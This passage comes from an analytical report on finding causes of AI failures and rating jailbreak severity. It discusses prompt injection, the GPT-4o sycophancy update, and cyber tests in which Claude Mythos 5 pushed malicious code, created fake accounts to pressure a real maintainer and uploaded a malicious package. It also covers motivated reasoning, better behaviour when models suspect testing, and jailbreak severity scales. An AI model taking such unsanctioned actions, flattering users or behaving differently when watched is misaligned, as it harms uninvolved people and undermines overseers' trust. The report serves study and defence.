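Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new families of attack, and finding new failures this way supports the theory. The support is indirect because an attack changes the prompt but not the training. They describe the mechanism behind such attacks as a hypothesis. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for these failures were insufficiently understood. It tries to refine the account by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered.

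*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports mismatched generalisation as a cause. It reports that attack techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, and attributes this to the narrow range of examples in safety training. That explanation is plausible, but combined attacks may also succeed because they are longer and more confusing than their parts. A more direct test would add some combinations to the safety training and then try different ones. If the model also became better at resisting those, narrow training data would be a much more convincing explanation.

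The two categories are also hard to tell apart from the prompt and answer alone. Both later papers give a harmful request presented as educational as an example of competing objectives. But the same jailbreak could work because the safety training contained few disguised requests, which would be mismatched generalisation. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about the cause, and reading the prompt and answer more carefully wouldn't help them.

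Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, ran an experiment that outsiders can't. It took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained and gave it the usual supervised fine-tuning. The team concluded that these two stages, rather than later ones such as reinforcement learning, seem to produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It had expected otherwise, and warns against assuming the same of other model families or future Gemini models. The experiment studied where safe behaviour comes from, so it doesn't explain any particular jailbreak, but it suggests that someone investigating why Gemini failed to refuse a request should check the example answers used in fine-tuning before the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

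### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

David C's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection is also an argument about causes. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect the same kind of fix.

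The SQL repair relies on the database's existing distinction between commands and values, which a language model doesn't make. David C mentions three lines of research that try to add this distinction: detecting injection attempts, training models to give real instructions priority, and marking which parts of a prompt are data. David C thinks all three impose the distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it.

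David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. For example, a stranger might email an assistant and trick it into using its access to its owner's private mail. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

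The lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and data does not necessarily rule out a proper fix. Language models have no built-in distinction between French and English either, yet they learn to tell the two apart very reliably. Training might likewise teach a model to ignore instructions in documents almost all the time. How often it fails has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the fact that the model works by predicting tokens.

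The best reply is that attackers look for the exceptions. A translation tool that mistakes French for English once in 100,000 sentences is excellent, but an attacker who finds the one phrasing in 100,000 that works can send it to everybody. With a parameterised query, no such phrasing exists. David C therefore seems right that the guarantee is missing, but how much this matters in practice is still an open question and will differ between products.

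The missing distinction between instructions and data is also an awkward entry for a cause field, because every failure of this kind depends on it and recording it doesn't help anyone tell one failure from another. Researchers could test its role by comparing an ordinary model with one built to handle instructions and data through separate channels. For an existing product, it is more useful to record the factors that vary, such as whose text the model reads and what it can do afterwards.

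### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI first gave a single cause for the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. The GPT-4o update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment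 was that together they may have caused the sycophancy.

The change OpenAI describes most fully is a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

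Withdrawing the update served as an experiment, because going back to the earlier version restored more balanced answers. This showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI names would mean training and comparing eight versions, and ten changes would require 1,024. Leaving out one change at a time would require far fewer versions and would show which changes the failure depended on. OpenAI reports no results of this kind, and its wording ("may have", "likely") is suitably cautious.

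OpenAI had also reduced the problem before the withdrawal by changing the system prompt on the Sunday night. An investigator who knew only that this helped might have blamed the old system prompt. A fix at one level can reduce a failure that began at another, so a successful fix is weak evidence of where the failure began.

Simon Willison, a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, thought the second one read like a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). That is fair, especially for the account of how the update got released. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI could establish these process failures from its own records, so they are much more certain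 than the explanation involving rewards.

### The July 2026 cyber test

The most thorough public work of this kind concerns an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July 2026 the institute was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what models can do.

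In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target might install. It submitted a malicious change to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with a prompt injection.

At the level of permissions, the cause is easy to find, since the model could not have reached the maintainer without internet access. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Internet access was therefore necessary but not sufficient, and something about the model's behaviour still needed explaining.

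The model explained its behavior by calling the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulation, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated human and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the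 responses to its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. They also asked the model directly about its situation.

| Change to the summary | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| About 4 clarifications | When asked, usually stated that the attack would be harmful and out of scope |
| All 16 clarifications | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs |
| All 16, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs |

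After the clarifications, the model answered questions differently but still attacked in all 25 runs. This sample could have missed a small effect, because a true attack rate of 89% would still produce 25 attacks in 25 runs about one time in 20. But the explanation predicted a large effect, which the data rule out, so the attack was not simply the result of a mistaken belief that correct information would fix.

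An explicit prohibition lowered the model's attack rate from 100% to 12%, far more than facts about the victim did, however many the model was given. Järviniemi and colleagues understandably emphasise the three runs in which the model ignored the prohibition, but the other 22 are more informative about causes. Being told not to attack appears to have affected the model's behaviour much more than evidence of who would suffer. The prohibition might have worked better still in the system prompt, where developers normally put such rules.

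Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions found in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depended on the wording of the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

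### The same behaviour with different causes

Anthropic had used a similar method in September 2026 on separate incidents from its own cyber tests. A misconfiguration had connected those tests to the internet, although the models were told in their prompts that they had no access. The company restarted each run from a chosen point, edited the evidence the model saw, and checked whether the model acted differently.

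In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Making it clearer that the environment was real had no meaningful effect until the evidence was unambiguous, when the model stopped. This differs somewhat from the institute's result, where even direct statements failed, but the situations and the edits were different. In another incident, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the rate of attacks fell significantly.

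A company that filed reports by behaviour would put these two incidents in one class, perhaps "attacks a real organisation during a test". But they respond to different changes, so a repair based on one might not work on the other. This is a serious problem for any class of failures grouped by similar outputs, and nobody could have found it by reading the reports.

Single transcripts can mislead in other ways. A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, broke into outside systems and stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. From the original transcript alone, it seemed to have gone wrong by mistake and corrected itself.

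### The search in the training

These experiments show which facts and instructions affect the behaviour, but not how the model came to behave that way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they do not know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

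Anthropic has that information but could not identify a single root cause either. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning. If the training tasks had directly rewarded the bias, it should have become more common during training, but it didn't. Adding more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Having too few of those tasks was therefore a contributing cause by the definition used here, but that doesn't explain where the bias came from.

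In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, against 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. If they behaved better because of that suspicion, they may not do so when they don't suspect a test.

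XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which of two factors explains the improvement. Both factors changed at once, so the comparison can't separate them, and the institute's caution seems right for now. Settling the matter would require a test that the newer models don't recognise as a test.

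### Whether to trust a model's stated reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators read it to find the causes of failures. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn this explanation, and it now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it wrote.

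The institute's researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. Another was that the date was 2026, although that was the correct year. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the situation was a simulation. Careless mistakes would presumably have favoured both conclusions, so the researchers call this "motivated reasoning". The term describes a pattern in the output, and the underlying mechanism is still unknown.

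Training could also change what a model writes without improving its behaviour. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

A developer can accidentally score a model's written reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward calculation when Anthropic trained its Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An investigator who relies on a model's reasoning should therefore find out whether that reasoning was ever scored during training, which usually only the developer can confirm.

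A model's written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses. Researchers got the idea that Mythos 5 attacked because it took its victim for a simulation from the model's own reasoning, and they could then test it. It is a mistake to copy the model's explanation into the cause field without testing it.

### Recording how certain a cause is

The AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods and Failures classification allows for this uncertainty. For each incident, an analyst records the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the technical failure that probably caused the harm. The analyst marks each technology and failure label as "known" if published reports support it, or "potential" if the analyst inferred it from knowledge of how such systems usually fail. The analyst can also attach the passage that supports a label.

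Labeling causes as "potential" suits a database that relies on press reports, because its analysts usually know even less about a system than a bounty hunter does. Experts may guess different causes, but readers can tell these guesses from findings. CWE labels don't include this qualifier, so readers can't tell whether a label came from a long investigation or a guess based on one screenshot.

A company could use the same distinction in reports about its own models, but call a cause "known" only if someone had changed it and seen the failure rate change. The GPT-4o record would then list the April update as a known cause and the thumbs-up reward as a potential one. It would also include the experiment that would settle whether the reward was a cause, which is to train the update again without it.

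## Rating how serious a reported failure is

A company has to decide how quickly to act on a report before it knows the cause, and for a trained model it may never learn the cause. In ordinary software, this decision is guided by a severity rating, which doesn't depend on the cause. An SQL injection and a missing password check get the same rating if they are equally easy to exploit and do the same damage. For models, severity ratings work for attacks on someone's data or account, but much less well for jailbreaks and hardly at all for failures with no attacker, even though they look like the easiest part of the software process to apply.

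### What a CVSS score measures

The usual rating is the CVSS score, which a non-profit called the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, describe how it works. An assessor answers eight questions about a vulnerability, each answer has a fixed weight, and a formula turns the weights into a score from 0 to 10. These are the questions in version 3.1, with answers for the search box that leaked orders in the invented shop:

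| Metric | Question | Search box |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can the attacker reach the fault? | Anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | No |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account? | No |
| User interaction | Does someone else have to do something? | No |
| Scope | Can the damage go beyond what the faulty component has authority over? | No |
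| Confidentiality | How much secret data leaks? | A lot |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker change? | Nothing |
| Availability | How badly does service suffer? | Not at all |

For these answers, the formula gives:

```
impact         = 6.42 × 0.56                       ≈ 3.595
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85  ≈ 3.887
score          = 3.595 + 3.887 ≈ 7.48, rounded up to 7.5
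```

A score of 7.5 is High, a band that runs from 7.0 to 8.9. Medium starts at 4.0 and Critical at 9.0.

The scope question is the hardest to apply to AI products. Suppose the hijacked email assistant leaks mail only when its owner asks it to read new messages, and the other answers are the same as for the search box. The score is 6.5 (Medium) if scope is unchanged and 7.4 (High) if it is changed. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope is unchanged because Word and the files are under the same authority. By that reasoning, an assistant that misuses its access to its owner's mail also leaves scope unchanged, but an assessor who treats the assistant and the mail server as separate authorities would disagree.

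That is a manageable problem, and software has it too. Jailbreaks are harder to rate because CVSS counts only three kinds of damage. A vulnerability that causes none of them scores 0, however easy the attack is, so a jailbreak that only gets a model to write out a weapon design would score 0. The Spanish chatbot record's score of 8.7 is hard to reconcile with this, unless the assessor counted prohibited answers as serious damage to the product.

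CVSS also has no good way to record a failure rate. It rates attack complexity as either low or high, so an injection that works on 7 attempts in 20 must be rated as one or the other. In *rethinking cvss scoring systems amidst ai safety and security*, the bug bounty platform Intigriti sensibly argues that CVSS, now at version 4.0, is the right tool for many AI security findings but that AI safety needs something specific to each customer.

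Even some security findings may get scores that are too low. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular task. The average CVSS score was 3.57 for skills with prompt injection, 2.30 for those with supply-chain problems and 1.84 for those that exposed data, all in the Low band. A language model judge still marked the last two groups as suspicious. *SkillVetBench*'s explanation is that the danger appears only when an agent follows the skill's instructions or fetches other software while running. That is plausible, but the judge could also have been too suspicious.

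### Microsoft's table for AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft rates AI vulnerabilities with a table instead of a formula. The version from November 2024 has three categories:

| Category | What the attacker does | What mainly decides the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inference manipulation | Changes a model's response with a planted instruction or an altered input | Whether the attacker gets another user's data or acts on their behalf, and whether the victim has to do anything |
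| Model manipulation | Tampers with a model's design, code or data during training | Whether the model affects anyone besides the attacker |
| Inferential information disclosure | Uses a model's answers to work out its training data, its parameters or other users' inputs | How confidential the information is |

Under the first category, Microsoft can rate a single weakness in three ways. If a planted email makes the assistant send private mail to a stranger without any action by the owner, Microsoft rates the vulnerability critical. If the owner first has to click something, the rating is important, one level lower. If the planted text only changes what the assistant writes, Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

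The model may be making the same mistake in all three cases. A developer could move a report from critical to important by requiring the owner to click before any mail goes out. The lower rating would be fair because the owner would be safer, but the model would still follow planted text just as often. Falling severity ratings therefore don't show that a company's model has improved.

Microsoft's view of the lowest case seems to have changed. Its 2023 *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* put a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker saw it, and gave it a higher severity if other users saw it or it affected decisions about them. If a planted email made the assistant tell its owner that a fake invoice was genuine, that would have counted as a vulnerability under the 2023 reasoning, but it looks like a content issue in the later table. The later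 table still applies the older test to poisoned training data, so the same false answer would be critical if the attacker had planted it during training. Microsoft may consider poisoning worse because it can affect every user of the model, which would be reasonable.

In the third category, Microsoft rates copying a confidential model as critical, reconstructing a confidential training record as important, and working out whether a particular record was in the training data as moderate at most. Extracting the system prompt is out of scope. Vulnerabilities in this category count only if the attacker can be confident enough in the inferred information, which is the closest the table comes to requiring a success rate. Microsoft also considers how easy a vulnerability is to exploit.

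Like Google's reward tiers, the table ranks failures mostly by damage to other users and to the company. It can't rank jailbreaks, because one that produces a rude poem and one that produces a working weapon design would both count as content issues.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The lack of an agreed scale for jailbreaks became a serious problem in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, when US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model. The government had never before restricted an AI model in this way. Resilient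 Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the controls to June 12 and adds that they also covered Mythos 5.

Anthropic described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had seen only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both could easily be true, because Anthropic was describing how many tasks the technique worked on and the government was describing who had reported it. Neither statement described what an attacker could now do that had been impossible a week earlier.

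The existence of a jailbreak could hardly have settled whether to withdraw a model, since few models would remain available if any jailbreak were enough. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Fable 5 that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. In April, the institute had also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

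Getting past a safeguard also doesn't always unlock something dangerous. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they block many harmless requests to avoid missing harmful ones. They are supposed to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Finding the ones those models can find is low-risk, and Anthropic would prefer to allow it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, the vulnerability-finding in Amazon's report was low-risk too. The exploit code is harder to excuse, because Anthropic tries to block automatic exploit writing even though defenders also use exploits.

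When the controls ended, Anthropic brought the model back with its new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked that result, according to Resilient Cyber. Quartz reports that Anthropic also promised some government partners earlier access to future models with important national-security capabilities.

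### Anthropic's jailbreak scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to judge jailbreaks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the aim as measuring a jailbreak's outcome and impact rather than simply whether one is possible. Anthropic's early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), scores each jailbreak on four axes:

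| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
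| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

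```
log(gain × breadth × ease × spread)
    = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(spread)
```

On a logarithmic scale, a score of zero means multiplying by one, so a useless but well-known jailbreak could still get a high total from the other three axes. To prevent this, Anthropic has a separate rule that if the capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and assigns CJS-0.

Failure rates affect two of the axes. An attack that needs many retries scores lower for ease of weaponisation. Capability gain is also lower if the model produces a lot of output and only an expert can tell which parts work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

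A rater may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer has no quick way to block the technique, or the jailbreak becomes more serious when combined with others. The first reason covers cases that the four axes would underrate, such as a narrow, unreliable jailbreak that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software.

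Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in a popular Java logging library. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. If someone did the same today, the jailbreak would rate only CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The rating changes even though the model's behaviour is the same. A CVSS base score wouldn't change this way, because it rates the vulnerability itself.

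Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports other examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and an SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### Who rates jailbreaks, and against what

The rule against lowering a level limits a developer's discretion, but a developer that rates its own model still chooses the four scores and can end the process by setting capability gain to zero. In June, Anthropic essentially argued that Amazon's researchers had gained nothing they couldn't have got from weaker models. If that was true of everything the technique made possible, Anthropic's new rule on zero capability gain would have made the report CJS-0. That rule is still a good one, but Anthropic wrote it just after a dispute it would have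 won under the rule, so someone else should check any capability gain score of zero.

Another reason for outside checks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, is that developers dispute the severity of findings, even those from Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

Resilient Cyber prefers that an independent body such as OWASP own the scale. OWASP already has a draft (version 0.8) of an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers poisoned data and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project, so it isn't fully independent either.

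CNAS wants the government to do the rating. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. This would test a developer's claim that a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do. Axios reports that federal agencies had until August 1 to create a process for measuring what leading models can do, which could provide a baseline for that test. But the process is classified, so outside researchers couldn't use it to challenge a rating.

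CNAS also proposes its own four axes. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or an agent's long task. This is a useful addition because a jailbreak that lasts for one answer helps much less with an attack that takes hundreds of steps. But CNAS doesn't explain how to combine the axes into a rating.

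The moving baseline can also make large gains look small. Suppose a new model comes out every two months, each slightly better at cyberattacks than the last. Every jailbreak would show only a small gain over what was already available, even if the gain over a year was enormous. Raters could reduce this problem by recording the date and the comparison tools, and by also comparing each jailbreak with a fixed set of older tools.

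They would also have to decide whether a rival's poorly protected model counts as an existing tool. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If a capability counts as available because it costs $300 to unlock in the least protected model, jailbreaks that unlock it in other models would be rated less serious. That would accurately describe the added risk, but it would also give each developer less reason to fix its own safeguards.

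Resilient Cyber's other main complaint is that the scale ignores where a model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS scores also leave this out, which is one reason a recent CISA directive stopped using them to set federal repair deadlines and adopted a method that considers the circumstances. The complaint is right about agents that attackers hijack, but it matters less for the misuse Anthropic is trying to rate, because a criminal who wants help attacking a hospital will connect the model to their own tools.

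CJS's most obvious limit is that it covers only cyber misuse. Its questions would also make sense for biology, but the answers would be harder to check. A rater can run a scanner to see whether it finds the same vulnerability, but can't safely test a pathogen design.

None of these scales is much use for failures with no attacker, such as invented court cases. For those, a company could estimate the harm directly. If a chatbot answers 200,000 legal questions a month and invents a case in 1% of its answers, it produces 2,000 false answers. If users catch 95% of these, they miss 100. The estimate is crude, but it shows that a low failure rate can be serious in a popular product.

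The scale may be spreading from one company to the industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Three of Anthropic's four axes measure much the same things. A shared scale would make ratings from different companies easier to compare, but developers would still write the rules for rating their own products.

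### How a report's wording changes its score

Raters usually start from a description written by the reporter. Bounties tend to pay more for severe problems, so reporters have a reason to describe everything a flaw could lead to. As reports pile up, companies are considering using language models to rate them. Feng and colleagues tested how well this works on 240 reports from huntr, using the CVSS answers that each vendor and reporter had agreed on.

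The eight models Feng and colleagues tested did poorly. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity band for 49.6% of the 240 reports, while always guessing Medium would have been right for 39.2%. Extra training raised one model to 56.3%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same reports, so that figure is probably too high.

The models also tended to overrate severity. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Overrating is worse than random error because it pushes minor problems ahead of serious ones in the queue.

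Feng and colleagues trace the errors to three kinds of misreading, based on a close look at four reports:

- **Possible damage counted as actual damage.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the reporter mentioned that this could lead to further access. The agreed answer was that no secret data leaked, but every model that gave a usable rating put the loss of confidentiality at High.
- **Large damage counted as changed scope.** All eight models gave the wrong answer for the Microsoft Word example.
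- **Missing information counted as the worst case.** Models often noted that a report was incomplete and then rated it higher.

The third is partly understandable, because one plausible attack can justify a high score, while a low score requires confidence that nothing worse is possible. Reports rarely include enough evidence for that confidence.

Most of the eight models were old by October 2026, when the study appeared. A current model, Claude Opus 5.5, used software tools to do the arithmetic correctly but still made the first kind of mistake. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. The model scored the flaw 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed.

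The researchers then had a model rewrite the report on a form with separate fields for what the attacker gains, what the demonstration showed and what the reporter says could follow. The last field doesn't count towards the score. Opus 5.5 now scored the flaw 4.2. The National Vulnerability Database had scored it 3.5 and huntr 8.1, so it is hard to say whether the new score was an improvement. The published scores disagreed for three of the four reports tested this way, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable judgements.

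The form would suit jailbreak reports even better, since their severity often depends on what someone might do with an answer. One field could record that the model wrote working code for a known vulnerability, and another could record that criminals might use the technique against hospitals. A rater could then compare the code with what older models produce before deciding how much weight to give the possible attacks on hospitals.

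## From one report to a fix for the whole class

Once a company decides that a report is serious, it can fix the reported failure or try to fix every failure with the same cause. The main reason to classify reports is the hope of doing the second. In ordinary software, the biggest success of this kind followed from counting root causes.

### Memory errors in Windows and Android

The Microsoft Security Response Center has sorted every vulnerability reported in Microsoft's products since 2004. Each year, about 70% of those with CVE numbers were memory errors, according to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code*. Most were in programs written in C and C++, languages in which programmers manage memory themselves. In a memory error, a program might write past the end of a list, use memory it has already released, or let two parts running at once change the same data.

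Careful programmers make these mistakes too. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) gives an example from the Edge browser. The code correctly checked that a position was inside a piece of text, but a later line could change the text's length before the program used the position. Moving the check fixes the fault, but a seemingly harmless reorganisation of the code could bring it back. Microsoft had tried training, code review and automated checking, but the 70% share had barely changed in over a decade.

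Memory-safe languages remove the cause by taking these decisions away from the programmer. C# and Java do this partly by cleaning up memory while the program runs, which can make the program slower and less predictable. Rust does most of the checking before the program runs, so it can be about as fast as C++. The Edge mistake is "impossible to express" in ordinary Rust, as Microsoft's *Why Rust for safe systems programming* (2019) puts it. Programmers can opt out of some checks, but only in blocks marked `unsafe`, so reviewers know where to look. CISA points out that code in such a language needs no further work to stay memory safe, but other defences need constant upkeep.

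Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. The first two columns of figures below come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) and a 2024 Google update, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
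| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 110 |

In 2025 the memory-safety share fell below 20%, but the share exaggerates the improvement because other kinds of vulnerability roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. If those had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2022 would have been 55%. In 2023 the share fell even though the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities rose. That number is better evidence, and it fell by 84% in five years. The drop also matters more than the totals suggest, because memory errors made up 86% of Android's critical vulnerabilities in 2022.

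Rust may not explain all of the change. Over the same years, Google added a memory allocator that makes some errors harmless, tools that detect errors on real devices, and more fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unexpected inputs. Google replies that other projects adopted these defences without a comparable shift. That is a good argument, but Google later acknowledged that work on the old code might explain why the results were better than its simulation predicted. The figures also count only the faults that people found and reported, so they would change if researchers looked for different ones.

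Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, which makes the size of the drop surprising. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities decay. People gradually find and fix the ones in old code, and code that nobody touches gains few new ones. If a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, then the density in five-year-old code, relative to new code, is:

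```
e^(−5 / 2.5) ≈ 0.135
```

This is about 7.4 times lower, so Google could leave most of the old code alone and concentrate on what it wrote next.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities is more than a thousand times lower in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure rests on a single vulnerability in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. One case is a small basis, but even at 5.6 cases, the usual 95% upper limit for a count of one, the density would be about 900 times below the historical figure of 1,000 per million lines. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its faults. If faults last 2.5 years on average before they are found, people would have found about 55% of those in two-year-old code, so the code's youth might change the ratio by a factor of about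 two, but not a thousand.

### What a code query searches for

A new language prevents future mistakes, but engineers use variant analysis to find existing ones. Microsoft did this with Semmle, a tool that turns source code into a database engineers can query, and published some of its queries.

One began with a faulty check in Chakra, Edge's JavaScript engine. A programmer wanted to detect sums too large for the space available, which wrap round to a small number:

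```
if (x + y < x) { /* the sum was too large */ }
```

Suppose x is 65,000 and y is 1,000, both stored as 16-bit numbers, which can't exceed 65,535. The programmer expects the sum to wrap round to 464, which is less than x, and trigger the check. But C++ converts such short numbers to a longer type before adding them, so the program compares 66,000 with 65,000 and the check doesn't trigger. The query looks for any sum of two short numbers that the code compares with one of them without first converting the sum back to a short type.

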